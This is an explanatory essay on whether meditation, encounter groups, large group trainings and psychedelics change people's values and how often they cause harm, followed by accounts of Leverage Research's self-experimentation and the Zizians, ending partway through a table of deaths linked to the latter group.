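Many meditators value even their worst experiences. About 90 per cent of the app users who had problems were glad to have taken part, nearly the same share as among those who had none. Baer and colleagues describe a study in which Lomas and colleagues interviewed 30 male Buddhists. All of them considered meditation valuable, and many said that their difficulties, including severe ones, had been important to their development. Two of the 30 had been in hospital. But Lomas and colleagues recruited only men who were still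 meditating, so the study excluded anyone who had quit in despair.

Value drift can make a person glad of how they have changed, so their gladness is better evidence that the change was good if they can still notice when something has gone wrong.

One man in the 2025 analysis had reason to welcome how he had changed, but he could still recognize when the change put him in danger. At about 35 he began to feel an "energy" that moved his body into yoga postures, and over many years he came to treat it as a spiritual guide. A psychiatrist might well have called this a delusion of being controlled, but the man never consulted one. He became a spiritual teacher and describes the result as peace and an opening of the heart. One day he felt the energy lift him out of the bath, walk him to a second-floor balcony and begin to raise his leg over the edge. He believed it wanted to fly and realized he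 would die if he let it, so he pulled back, trembling. He kept following the energy after that but no longer assumed he could always trust it.

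## Do group training and psychedelics change people's values, and how often do they harm?

In the 1960s and 1970s, many Americans joined encounter groups, hoping to change themselves much faster than the meditators who spend decades trying. In each group, eight to twenty people met for hours or days, dropped their usual manners, and told one another what they felt and how the others came across. Most participants were healthy and wanted what the movement called "growth."

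Yalom's *Theory & Practice* (1995) traces the method to a 1946 workshop on racial tensions in Connecticut, run by the social psychologist Kurt Lewin. Later leaders adopted Lewin's idea of "unfreezing". They took away status, small talk and ordinary rules, and challenged what members believed and valued, so that members could try out new attitudes. The groups also had their own values. They rewarded honesty and admitting weakness, and gave no credit for success at work.

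### The Stanford experiment

Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles ran the most extensive controlled test of these groups and published it in 1973. They offered an encounter group as a course at Stanford University, and 210 undergraduates signed up. They randomly divided the students among 18 groups, which each met for 30 hours in all. Experienced leaders from nine schools of thought ran 16 of the groups, and the other two followed taped instructions. Another 69 similar students took the same tests without joining a group.

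The tests covered self-esteem, values, friendships and major decisions. Students took them before the course, right after it and six months later, and the researchers also collected ratings from leaders, fellow members and friends. About a third of the students who started the course improved, and three-quarters of those kept the improvement for at least six months. The controls changed much less in either direction. Forty students dropped out before attending half the meetings.

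The researchers classed sixteen students, or 8 per cent, as casualties, meaning that they became more distressed or coped less well as a direct result of the group and were still worse off at least six months later. Some had been attacked by the leader or other members. Others could not produce the emotion the group demanded, or had hoped for a cure that a 30-hour course could not give. Before the course, the casualties had entirely favourable opinions of encounter groups, while the students who later gained most were cautious.

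Earlier reports had made the groups look safer. The organization that ran most of the early groups counted only 33 people out of 14,200 who had to leave because of a disruptive reaction, but that count would miss anyone who finished a course and was still miserable months later. Another report gave four bad outcomes among 1,200 YMCA directors, but the investigators had interviewed only 16 of them.

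The Stanford leaders recognized only two of the 16 casualties. The researchers had much more success when they asked students to name members who had been hurt. Anyone named by more than one member of their group was very probably a casualty. Members' enthusiasm was a less reliable guide, since some casualties still recommended encounter groups to others. Students who viewed the experience as productive outnumbered those who viewed it negatively by 4.7 to one when the groups ended, and by 2.3 to one six months later.

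Yalom reports that no student who was worse off at the end of a group had moved into the improved category six months later. The groups with many casualties also produced few of the students who gained most. Both findings count against many leaders' belief that a person might have to be badly shaken in order to grow and would recover afterwards, at least over the six months the researchers could observe.

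### Which leaders did harm?

A leader's school of thought predicted little about how the leader behaved. The two gestalt therapists, for instance, behaved no more like each other than like the other leaders. The researchers therefore grouped leaders by their observed behavior. "Energizers" were charismatic and demanding, confronted members as well as supporting them, and were strongly attached to a belief system and its founder. "Providers" were caring, explained a good deal, and applied less pressure. Smith compares the results in *What is the effect of being in an encounter group?*

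| | Energizers (5 leaders) | Providers (3 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 17% | 3% |
| Dropped out | 17% | 8% |
| Members' self-esteem | Fell | Rose |
| Members' view of other people | Simpler, and they liked them less | More complex, and they liked them better |

The Energizers' students were the most enthusiastic of all when the groups ended, but six months later a third of them had changed their minds. One Energizer, whose group had three casualties, described his students as "too infantile to take responsibility for themselves" and said he had just gone ahead and had a good time.

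Since the researchers assigned students at random, it is unlikely that fragile people had chosen the fiercest leaders. But each group had only about a dozen students, so the Providers' 3 per cent comes to a single person. The theory behind the comparison is also less well supported than the comparison itself. Lieberman, Yalom and Miles explained their results by four dimensions of leadership, which were stimulating emotion, caring, explaining, and managing the group. *Dimensions of Leadership and Leadership Style Among Group Intervention Specialists* reports that when 204 experienced leaders answered a questionnaire on nearly the same characteristics, their answers did not fall into those four dimensions.

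Smith also doubts that the groups harmed anyone who would otherwise have been well. The researchers reported a casualty rate of 3 per cent among the controls, but they counted only controls who entered therapy. For the groups, they interviewed people and judged each case, so they included some who felt bad but never sought treatment. Seven of the group casualties entered therapy, which is also 3 per cent of participants, so by this measure the groups don't appear to have added any risk to ordinary student life.

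Smith is right that the 8 and 3 per cent figures can't be compared, but his own comparison isn't quite fair to the critics of encounter groups. He counts every control who entered therapy, but leaves out group members who entered it for reasons the researchers judged unrelated to the group. Including those students would raise the groups' rate above 3 per cent, though some of them had probably joined a group because they were already looking for help. This dispute affects the difference between leaders less than the overall rate, because the researchers looked for casualties in the same way in every group.

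It is harder to say how far the students' values changed, because the researchers combined all the measures into one overall judgment of each student. Yalom (1975) reports in *New Directions in Group Therapy* that members who were active, influential and in tune with their group's values tended to do well, while members whom the others considered deviant were likely to do badly. Some of the apparent growth may therefore have been the comfort of fitting in.

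### est and the Forum

As encounter groups declined, companies began selling larger versions of them. In est (Erhard Seminars Training) and its successor, the Forum, up to several hundred people spent long days in one room while a trainer lectured, questioned individuals and led exercises. Langone (1998) notes in *Large Group Awareness Trainings* that trainers restricted even toilet breaks. The central message was that people can change their lives by changing how they interpret them.

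Psychiatrists soon reported that some people developed psychotic symptoms after est. *Psychiatric disturbances associated with Erhard Seminars Training* describes five cases, with symptoms including grandiosity, paranoia and delusions. Only one of the five people had a psychiatric history. *Psychiatric disturbances associated with Erhard Seminars Training: II* (1977) adds two more cases and suggests that the trainers' authoritarian style may have led vulnerable people to identify with someone who was attacking them. That resembles what happened under the Energizers. But hundreds of thousands of people took est, and a few of them would have become psychotic in any given month even without the training.

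*Effects of large group awareness training on participants' psychiatric status* (1987) reports diagnostic interviews with more than 300 participants, which found a small number of stress reactions and no psychiatric casualties. If 1 per cent of trainees became casualties, a sample of 300 would contain none only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true rate was probably below 1 per cent. This is compatible with the Stanford figure, because a psychiatric interview would miss many students whom Lieberman, Yalom and Miles counted as harmed.

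The company that ran the Forum paid for a study in which Jeffrey Fisher and colleagues compared 83 people who took the course in 1985 with 52 similar people who didn't. About a month afterwards, the participants felt slightly more in control of their lives. That difference had disappeared after eighteen months, and the researchers found no lasting effect, good or bad, on any other measure.

The study with the strongest design took place in an American federal prison. Of 313 inmates who volunteered for est, researchers randomly chose 150 to take it and put the rest on a waiting list. Langone, who is critical of these trainings, considers the study's method among the best. The trained men gave somewhat better answers on psychological tests, but the training didn't change their physiological measurements or their behaviour over the following year, including their work performance and how many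 incidents they were involved in. They had learned to describe themselves differently, or perhaps they felt better without acting differently.

Other kinds of group training have done better. *Group Sensitivity Training*, a meta-analysis of 63 studies, reports an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 73 per cent of untrained people. The effect was larger on behaviour than on what people said about themselves, the reverse of the prison result. But sensitivity training began as practice in dealing with other people, and someone can become a better listener without changing their values.

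Surveys of graduates exaggerate how much these courses change values, because the people who sign up differ from everyone else. *Characteristics of participants in the Forum, psychotherapy clients, and control participants* (Rubinstein, 2005) describes research by Yechiel Klar and colleagues, who found that people about to take such a training were more distressed than their peers and already held values closer to the ones it taught. Distressed people often feel better after a few months whatever they do. A researcher who met these people only afterwards would find that they felt better and valued personal responsibility, and might credit the course with both.

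### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD can produce within hours experiences that meditators may wait years for. Many users describe these experiences as revelations about the nature of reality. To test whether the resulting beliefs last, Timmermann and colleagues surveyed several hundred people online before and after a psychedelic ceremony or retreat (*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, 2021). On average, people moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, and towards panpsychism, the view that everything has some degree of mind. They also became more fatalistic. That shift faded, but the others were still present after six months.

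People who book psychedelic retreats are unusual, and they meet guides and companions there who hold firm views about the nature of reality. Timmermann and colleagues therefore also looked at a trial that randomly assigned 59 people with depression to psilocybin therapy or an ordinary antidepressant, and found a similar shift. Random assignment makes it much more plausible that the treatment caused the change. However, patients usually know when they have taken a full dose of psilocybin, and the treatment included hours with therapists as well as the drug.

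Later results conflict. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues surveyed people about a past psychedelic experience and found that belief in consciousness beyond human beings had risen. But they had recruited people who said the experience had changed their beliefs, so a rise was almost guaranteed. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that Nayak's team then followed people over time and found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs. It is reasonable to conclude that psychedelics change some people's picture of reality, but that the average change is smaller than the early surveys suggested.

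Even a lasting change of this kind needn't be a change of values. Suppose someone who has always cared about anything that can feel comes home from a retreat believing that trees can feel. They may now refuse to cut down an oak, although what they care about for its own sake hasn't changed.

### Do psychedelics change political or personal values?

The evidence that psychedelics change people's values is weak. In a 2017 online survey of nearly 900 people, Matthew Nour and colleagues found that those who had used more psychedelics were more liberal, less authoritarian and felt closer to nature. But people with such views may be more willing to take illegal drugs. Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) measured attitudes before and after treatment, and reported that patients given psilocybin for depression became less authoritarian. However, the study had only seven patients, all of them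 knew what they had taken, and recovering from depression could itself have made them less authoritarian.

Researchers can partly separate a drug's effects from those of recovery by comparing it with another treatment. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2023) compared personality changes in the same trial of 59 patients. After psilocybin, people were less neurotic and more open to experience. People given the ordinary antidepressant changed in much the same way, with no convincing differences between the groups. Without that comparison, the increase in openness would have looked like a specific effect of psilocybin. However, personality traits aren't values, and 59 people are too few to rule out a modest difference between the treatments.

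### Lasting difficulties

Jules Evans and colleagues (2023) collected accounts from 608 people who had difficulties lasting more than a day after taking a psychedelic. The most common were anxiety, existential struggle, feeling cut off from other people, and a sense that they or the world were unreal. The problems lasted more than a year for about a third of these people, and more than three years for about a sixth. People who had taken the drug with a guide reported a narrower range of difficulties. As with the interviews of distressed meditators, everyone in the sample had difficulties, so we can't use these fractions to estimate how often psychedelics cause them.

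A survey of the general population is more useful for estimating the risk. Otto Simonsson and colleagues (2023) identified 613 American adults who had taken a classic psychedelic. About 41 per cent had had a challenging, difficult or distressing experience with one, and 9 per cent said that such an experience had impaired them for longer than a day.

The 9 per cent rate for psychedelic users is close to the share of American meditators who reported impairment, and to the 8 per cent of Stanford students who became casualties, but only because the studies defined harm differently. The psychedelic figure includes anyone who judged that they had been impaired for more than a day at some point in their lives, whereas the Stanford figure includes only students whom researchers judged to be worse off for at least six months after one particular course. By the Stanford standard, the rate for psychedelics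 would surely be lower than 9 per cent, but nobody has measured it. Ranking the three practices by danger would require the same definition and follow-up period for all of them.

### Where does the new belief come from?

One explanation of these changes is that the experience makes people suggestible, and they then take their new beliefs from the setting. Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2015) gave ten healthy volunteers LSD on one day and a placebo on another, and asked them to imagine suggested experiences, such as eating an orange. The imagined experiences felt more real on LSD. Psychedelics also tend to produce a strong feeling of having learned something true. Someone who has this feeling while listening to a healer or a therapist may attach it to whatever idea comes up.

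The anthropologist David Dupuis observed Western visitors at a centre in the Peruvian Amazon where they drank ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew. Through conversations with the staff, the visitors gradually learned to recognize spirits and demons in their visions. In a London clinic, they might have learned to interpret the same visions as childhood memories.

A rival explanation is that the experience has content of its own. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* draws on the philosopher Walter Stace, who thought that mystical experiences share a core idea, that a single conscious and sacred reality lies behind the one we perceive. If so, people's beliefs should shift in the same direction wherever they take the drug. Timmermann and colleagues did find similar shifts at retreats and in a hospital trial, which favours this view a little.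 They also found that the shifts were larger in people who were already more impressionable, and were linked to how emotionally in tune people felt with those around them, which fits the suggestibility explanation better. The two explanations could both be partly true. An experiment could distinguish between them by giving everyone the same dose and randomly assigning participants to guides with different beliefs.

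The findings on encounter groups also fit the suggestibility account, even though no drug was involved. The most charismatic leaders produced the most enthusiasm at the end of the course, but much of it disappeared once the students were away from those leaders. Brandt designed his test of rational desires to exclude this kind of influence.

Suggestion can pass on truths, as when a child believes a good teacher. But if a person would have come to a different belief with a different guide, her belief is no sign that she has learned something, unless there was good reason to pick that guide. Suppose a woman takes psilocybin and becomes certain that the universe is conscious and that she has avoided her brother for years out of pride. The two insights may feel equally deep, and what the therapist said beforehand may have influenced both. She can test the second by calling her brother or asking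 a friend who remembers the quarrel. For the first, she has little to go on except her feeling of certainty, and she would probably have felt just as certain about spirits if she had gone to a guide in Peru.

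## What happened when Leverage Research staff tried to redesign their own minds?

Leverage Research was a small non-profit, based for most of its existence in Oakland, California, where from 2011 to 2019 researchers studied the human mind by examining and altering their own. The staff thought they had an agreed way to test new beliefs about themselves, which people usually lack when they come home from a psychedelic ceremony with a new belief.

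Leverage Research, which had about 45 people at its peak, was founded by Geoff Anders, who trained as a philosopher. As a teenager he had planned to work out philosophy first, then psychology, then how societies function, and finally to improve the world as much as possible. The organization's own history of the project (Leverage Research, 2023) describes it as, among other things, "a stealth attempt to pull off the human self-improvement cycle". If the staff came to understand people better, they could improve themselves, including their ability to understand people, and each round would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI working out what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. Leverage's staff tried to make those changes in themselves.

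The fullest outside account is Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*, published in 2026. Laurenson interviewed Anders and several of his former staff on the record, and professional fact-checkers reviewed the article. She is also a close friend of James Dama, one of the main sources, and says she has sensed "demonic" things herself. Both facts could bias her account, though the article gives Anders's side of the main disputes.

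Secrecy makes the case harder to judge. From April 2012 Leverage restricted what staff could share, partly out of concern that others might misuse the group's discoveries. Years after the project ended, the forum post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* collected basic facts that people close to the group knew but nobody had yet published in one place.

### A theory of the mind and a way to read it

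Anders drafted his theory, Connection Theory, in 2008. It treats people as more logical than they look. Everyone has certain basic goals and does whatever they believe will achieve them. A bad habit persists because some belief makes it seem useful, so to get rid of the habit you find the belief and change it. Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) gives a later version with six rules, four of which matter most here:

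- A person's beliefs change to explain what they sense, but only where they are paying attention, and they become consistent with nearby beliefs before they become consistent overall.
- A person always believes that their basic goals will be achieved.
- A person's basic goals do not change.
- People act in accordance with what they believe will happen.

Basic goals are roughly what a person cares about for its own sake, so the third rule implies that nobody's values can change, however much they work on themselves. If the rule is right, John Stuart Mill, who lost his desire to reform the world in 1826, had only ever wanted reform as a means to something else. Researchers who accepted the rule would have had no reason to watch for value drift.

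Staff applied the theory by drawing charts made of boxes and arrows. They asked someone to name an action, then asked what was good about it, then what was good about that, until they reached a basic goal. They also asked what the person felt unable to do. Suppose a woman wants respect and believes she can't speak in public, so she spends her evenings writing papers. If she comes to believe that she can speak, the theory predicts that her plans for winning respect will rearrange themselves around the new belief. Early charts took about 40 hours, and a full one had between 150 and 950 boxes.

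The researchers soon decided that people's ordinary answers were unreliable, and in 2014 they developed a technique called belief reporting. You resolve to tell the truth, then say a sentence such as "I am good at my job", and often its opposite. If the words come smoothly and feel right, you believe them. If you hesitate, shrug or feel some resistance, you don't, whatever you would say in conversation. Leverage called the opinions people would merely assert "endorsements".

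In June 2014 the staff decided psychological training was their most promising line of work and turned down a $10 million venture fund to concentrate on it. From May 2015 they practised it mainly on themselves.

### What people say improved

Nevin Freeman, the fifth person to join Leverage, used to feel uncomfortable walking past people in the street. He and a colleague traced the feeling to his beliefs about how society labels some people as creepy, and they discussed those beliefs until he felt them change. He felt waves of tingling and relaxation, and afterwards he was noticeably less anxious in public.

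Another researcher had sought treatment for incapacitating cluster headaches since she was seven. In 2016 colleagues helped her chart her beliefs about a nerve that a doctor had linked to the headaches, and she felt so sure of a cure that she marked the date on her calendar. In 2024 she told Laurenson that the headaches were much better and that she no longer lost days to them. Some staff also used charting to raise their scores in a computer game that depends on quick reflexes.

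Freeman's story is easy to believe, since cognitive behavioural therapy also treats social anxiety by having people examine the beliefs behind it. The other two stories are weaker evidence, because cluster headaches come in bouts and can disappear for years without treatment, and people get better at games with practice.

Anders had an argument for not worrying too much about this. He asked Tyler Alterman, who had worked in psychology laboratories, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again, and asked whether he would need a controlled trial to believe the pills worked. Alterman and others concluded that they should look for effects so large that they wouldn't need a controlled trial. Floating would be convincing because people never do it otherwise and any bystander could see it. The argument doesn't work for headaches and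 anxiety, because they come and go on their own and only the sufferer can feel them.

### Bodywork

Around 2016 the staff began to find parts of their minds oddly hard to focus on. The most promising way to deal with this came from outside psychology. In 2015 a funder had introduced some of them to an energy healer, at a session where normally reserved colleagues wept, shook and went into trances. In 2017 the same funder sent them a practitioner of bodywork (touching or pressing the body for therapeutic effect), and Leverage took him on as a visiting lecturer.

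Emily Crotteau, who had studied mathematics and biology, then helped develop a combined method in which a colleague charted a person while Crotteau touched them and "read" their body for ideas they didn't know they had. Later, some researchers tried to read people's bodies from several feet away. According to Leverage Research, people constantly exchange detailed information without words and can learn to notice it with training.

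During one session, Anders pictured a warehouse with packages moving along conveyor belts. He described it to Crotteau and another colleague, who exclaimed that they had found the warehouse too. Anders thought this was weird, but these people worked together, many of them shared a building, and they spent much of their time describing their inner lives to one another, so an image could easily have passed between them in conversation. Freeman proposed a basic test in which the person doing the reading would only have to say whether someone was standing behind a wall. Colleagues brought him cases they considered proof, but he could always think of another way they might have got the information.

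By 2016, Leverage recruiters were warning candidates that its methods could hurt them. They read out a passage from an internal handbook and listed apparent side effects, which included twitching, shaking, severe depression, paranoia, nightmares and sexual arousal. Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, heard the warning and joined anyway in 2017, partly because a bodywork demonstration seemed to have eliminated his tolerance to caffeine. After moving in, he sometimes heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls, and people assured him that this was a standard result of the psychology programme.

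The warning let candidates make a more informed choice, but it may also have made later problems easier to dismiss. Someone told that paranoia is a side effect may treat it as a stage to get through, when in another job it would be a reason to stop.

### The meeting of 4 July 2018

By 2018 the staff said a colleague had been "taken out" if they couldn't do their normal work after a bodywork session. They were also increasingly using the word "emergency" for cases in which someone was, for example, screaming or convulsing and needed hours or days of help. Crotteau herself was getting headaches and crippling anxiety after experiments.

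On 4 July she called a safety meeting and brought a list of the harms she had seen. People who received bodywork had suffered bad headaches, fever, nausea and fear, and some couldn't bear to be around others. Practitioners had also suffered headaches, nausea and exhaustion. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears, rashes, an aversion to touch, and unpleasant mental images that wouldn't go away. Crotteau was horrified and recommended slowing the research down.

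Anders rebuked her soon afterwards. Crotteau says he suggested that she had done something bad by making colleagues less willing to experiment, while Anders says he believed that she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. The accounts differ on his motive, but he doesn't dispute the symptoms in either. Laurenson cites money as another reason for haste. Bodywork impressed funders quickly, and the previous year Anders had promised one of them that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of their disciplines within three years.

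Anders had the most power to stop the research, and nobody outside the group was in a position to overrule him. But he was also experimenting on himself, which may have made him a worse judge of whether to slow down. That April, an employee he was involved with had discovered that he was secretly in a relationship with another colleague. Six years later, he told Laurenson that this was the worst thing he had done, and that "during this time, my own reasoning did not work nearly as well", perhaps because of the psychological experiments.

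Crotteau thought about leaving but stayed because she expected things to get very bad and wouldn't abandon her colleagues. Several others say they exhausted themselves and did things they believed to be psychologically dangerous because they cared about one another and wanted the organization to survive. Their values seem to have changed very little, and their loyalty kept them in a place that was harming them.

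### Fear of contagion

Dama's troubles began that summer, after he went to help a colleague he was dating through an emergency. He again had nightmares, pains and catatonic episodes, which he hadn't had for years. When he examined them with Leverage's techniques, he seemed to recover childhood memories, though he knew such memories are unreliable. He was often enraged, became afraid to drive, and sent his former doctoral adviser a reply that he now calls "unhinged". During a panic attack he judged himself unfit to continue a long relationship and ended it.

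Meanwhile, the staff were trying to explain what they sensed in one another. They perceived things in the mind's eye that sometimes seemed to have a will of their own, and called them "intention objects". Some called them demons. Others thought they were mental patterns that people might pass on through tone and expression, and many weren't sure what to believe. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, which is based on interviews with ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups, Brennan reports that "demons" began as a metaphor, but many researchers gradually came to take it literally.

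In late 2018 several people concluded that the objects were contagious. Staff remember the following months as the "Intention War" because, if so, angry colleagues might be infecting one another on purpose. Tee Barnett's team told him that he was passing on objects without knowing it and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. They said they could sense the objects on him even if he couldn't. Barnett found the team's cleansing meditations surprisingly helpful, but he refused to stop seeing his friend and left the team. He says he was still curious about the research but would not let people control him on that basis.

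Dama helped set up a coalition of the teams to share information. In its model, the objects spread like a virus and exploited people's emotional weaknesses. Staff could supposedly become immune by finding and healing those weaknesses, which meant more of the introspection that had become frightening. Leverage kept hiring, although Crotteau, who had once led recruitment, suggested that it stop. At a meeting in August 2018, she had cried while new recruits listened in shock to a discussion of "magic".

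In mid-2019 Anders spoke to one of the leaders of the psychology work and found her worn down and miserable. On 30 June he gathered the staff, told them that the project no longer fulfilled its function, and wept as he took their photographs off the wall where Leverage displayed its teams. Leverage Research attributes the failure to poor management, a breakdown in coordination between teams, and the difficulty of what it calls intention research, which also appeared to be harming some of the researchers. A much smaller organization continues under the same name.

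### Why the checks failed

The staff read philosophy of science, watched films about cults to avoid becoming one, and tested their theory against what people did next, so they were not simply gullible. Part of the trouble was how those tests worked.

Brennan gives the example of someone who belief-reports that he doesn't love his partner. The report might reflect only a moment's irritation, but if he trusts the technique, he could end the relationship because of it. Connection Theory makes this mistake easy because it counts hesitation over the words "I love her" as a missing belief, and his considered opinion that he does love her as a mere endorsement.

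Suppose he leaves her and then checks whether the report was true. The quickest check Leverage Research describes is another belief report, and by now "I don't love her" may well come more smoothly, since he has told his friends so and acted on it. In the experiments on choice blindness, people who gave arguments for an answer they had never chosen moved further towards it. A second check is to see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. His behaviour has changed that way, but he left because he believed the report, so his leaving can't show that it was true.

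In its summary, Leverage gives the most weight to large, lasting and abrupt changes in behaviour. This standard is reasonable when someone can tell, without relying on the theory, whether they have reached their goal. Freeman wanted to walk down a street without dread, and he could tell whether he did. A man who has left his partner has no similar way to check whether he loved her. We would also expect large, abrupt changes from people who act promptly on a mistaken report.

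Leverage Research also acknowledges that an investigator could sometimes change another person's belief reports just by changing their own intention. It replies that such effects are fairly easy to spot when the beliefs are conscious, and that the basic rules hold even when an investigator is interfering. But the reports were supposed to test those rules, so this reply is circular. When two people read a third person differently, they would look for a concept stuck in one reader's attention and remove it, after which their readings became more alike. This would make them agree more often even if both were wrong.

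The summary also says that future researchers will find apparent counterexamples to the general claims, and that a brief examination will show they aren't counterexamples. The rules make it easy to explain such cases away. If a man says he has lost all hope of getting the one thing he wants, the second rule requires that he still believes, on some level, that he will get it, so the researcher keeps looking for the hidden belief or decides that the man wants something else. Leverage Research reports that the staff found no violations of the rules in seven years. That would be stronger evidence for the rules if the staff had said in advance what would count as a violation.

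According to Brennan, Leverage staff turned to bodywork partly because they realized that the theory didn't fully explain the mind. But the new methods were harder to check than the old ones. When three women separately told Crotteau that they had dreamed of being sexually attacked by a figure resembling one of their colleagues, she and others suspected that the colleague was unconsciously causing the dreams. They talked to the colleague, which settled nothing, and wondered whether to ask for more introspection. A denial could not have cleared the colleague, because the supposed cause was unconscious.

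### What former staff dispute

Most of this became public because Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published the essay *My Experience with Leverage Research* in 2021. According to Laurenson, Curzi described months of near-constant terror at being "mentally invaded", hours of prayer to get rid of demons she felt she had caught from colleagues, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Many former colleagues support her but say she got things wrong about other people. Some, for instance, admit using the word "séance" but think she misrepresented what they were doing. Leverage Research accepts that her bad experiences were genuine but disputes much of the rest of her account.

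In the forum discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirms much of Curzi's account, including the belief that Connection Theory had "solved psychology". This person heard no talk of demons, which fits the other accounts, since the research that led to such talk came later.

Another former employee, Cathleen, replied to Curzi with *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*. She argued that anyone who explores the mind widely and deeply is likely to discover very strange things. Leverage Research calls her account the most extensive and accurate so far, but also names her as one of the people who had a very bad time on the project.

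Leverage's own inquiry estimated that three to five of about 45 people (roughly 7 to 11 per cent) had very negative experiences, and that most people's experience was good. Laurenson writes of dozens of stories of breakdowns and heartbreaks, along with occasional breakthroughs. Both accounts could be true, because a broken heart needn't make someone's whole time at Leverage very negative. But Leverage was investigating itself, and Crotteau and Dama, who both took part, say the inquiry "whitewashed" what happened. They have since married each other, so they aren't fully independent witnesses. The rate of very negative experiences was probably higher among people who did a lot of the most intense work, because the overall figure includes teams that had little to do with bodywork or intention research.

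Leverage's later publications also differ somewhat on the danger. The 2023 history calls self-improvement "broadly safe to explore". The 2024 summary warns that learning to read other people's minds without words can be "deeply disturbing" and tells researchers to weigh the risks as they would for experiments on the body.

The most serious disputed claim is that somebody became psychotic. Curzi believed that at least one person had "a full-on psychic break", by which she probably meant a psychotic one. Laurenson contacted the person Curzi most likely had in mind and that person's boss. The person denied it, and the boss said they had done their job normally throughout. Nobody claims that a professional diagnosed anyone at Leverage with psychosis, and Laurenson concludes that there is little evidence that anyone became psychotic.

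That conclusion seems right on the available evidence, but people can break down without becoming psychotic. Neither Crotteau nor Dama feels fully recovered, and he still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive and has trouble working. In their denial, the person Laurenson contacted said they had talked strangely to colleagues at the time because that was how people in the psychology programme talked. If so, colleagues could no longer tell from strange talk that someone was ill.

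## What happened to the Zizians and to others around the rationalist movement?

The people most harmed by Leverage's experiments had trouble working or driving, but they still cared about much the same things as before. The Zizians, another Californian group that tried to uncover hidden parts of the mind, seem to have had almost the opposite problem. They held simple, absolute moral views and kept acting on them, and authorities have linked the group to six deaths.

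Both groups had ties to the rationalist movement, a community based largely in the San Francisco Bay Area that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more clearly. Its members try to reason carefully and act on their conclusions, and many expect advanced AI to threaten human survival. Brennan, who belongs to the movement, considers it "remarkably functional" as a whole but counts perhaps half a dozen small groups within it that developed very strange beliefs.

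The most notorious of these is the Zizians, named after "Ziz", the pen name of Jack LaSota, whose blog began with advice on motivation and habits. LaSota's lawyers say she avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged* (2026).

### Two people in every head

Much of what outsiders know about the group's ideas comes from LaSota's blog and from *The Zizians*, by a hostile critic who uses the pseudonym Mojave. Mojave wanted to stop people from joining and may have picked out the most alarming material, but wrote before any of the killings, so hindsight didn't influence the description.

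According to Mojave, LaSota distinguished a person's "core", which decides what to pursue, from the skills and identity built around it. In LaSota's theory, each hemisphere of the brain has its own core, so every human is two people, who may have different values. Most cores are "nongood", meaning that they commit fully only to their own survival or to protecting their offspring. LaSota held that about one person in twenty has a single good core, about one in 400 has two, and nobody can change their cores.

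Like Leverage's rule that basic goals never change, this theory implies that reflection can reveal your values but can't improve them. It also gave LaSota a good deal of authority. Mojave writes that LaSota considered herself "double good" and told nearly every recruit that they had one good hemisphere. A recruit who believed her could blame any doubts about the group on the other one.

Members looked for their two selves through sleep practices meant to rest one hemisphere of the brain while the other stayed awake. Unlike dolphins, people don't sleep this way, although one hemisphere may sleep more lightly than the other in an unfamiliar place. The practices left people exhausted and disoriented, and Mojave suspects they may have produced the feeling of being two people instead of revealing it. A severely sleep-deprived person who has been told to expect a second self is unlikely to judge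 well whether she has found one.

The group's moral views were just as uncompromising. LaSota wrote that she once killed four ants in a bathtub so she could shower before work. She wasn't sure ants had feelings, but she weighed them as if they were four people and decided that going to work smelling bad would do more harm, given what was at stake for the world. According to Mojave, she also believed that once superintelligent AI exists, people should be tried and punished for having eaten meat.

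According to Mojave, the Zizians thought that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham had more or less settled morality two centuries ago. They therefore saw attempts to "figure out human values", including attempts by AI safety researchers, as an excuse for not acting on what everyone should already know. If they were right, there would be nothing left to discover through idealized reflection.

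### Never surrender

The doctrine that people most often connect with the violence came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Suppose you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, you should take only the closed box. Roughly, you should choose as though you were setting a policy that the predictor could foresee.

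The same reasoning can favour resisting threats. A blackmailer who can tell that you will never pay has no reason to blackmail you. Let p be the chance that someone threatens you if you are known to give in, and y what you lose each time you do. Let q be the chance that someone threatens you if you are known to fight, and f what you lose in a fight. Fighting is the better policy only if

q × f < p × y

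If giving in loses you 10 and fighting loses you 100, a reputation for fighting is worth having only if it prevents more than nine-tenths of the threats. It might do that with a blackmailer who studies his victims. But a police officer who stops a car usually knows nothing about the driver's policy, so the driver is about as likely to be threatened either way, and always fighting loses about ten times as much as giving in.

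Mojave writes that the Zizians ignored this condition and thought it was never right to surrender, however strong the other side was. But functional decision theory recommends holding out only when the other side's behaviour depends on whether you would hold out.

In 2019, LaSota and four others in masks and black robes occupied the venue of a reunion held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. Armed police surrounded the protesters, who turned out to be unarmed, while a helicopter flew overhead. The protesters screamed at the police. Mojave thinks the rule against surrender probably had something to do with this, but admits to guessing.

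### Six deaths

| Date and place | Who died | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | A member of the group, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Prosecutors charged other members over the attack |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko, shot at home | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder in June 2026; she has denied any involvement |
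| January 2025, California | Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack | Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
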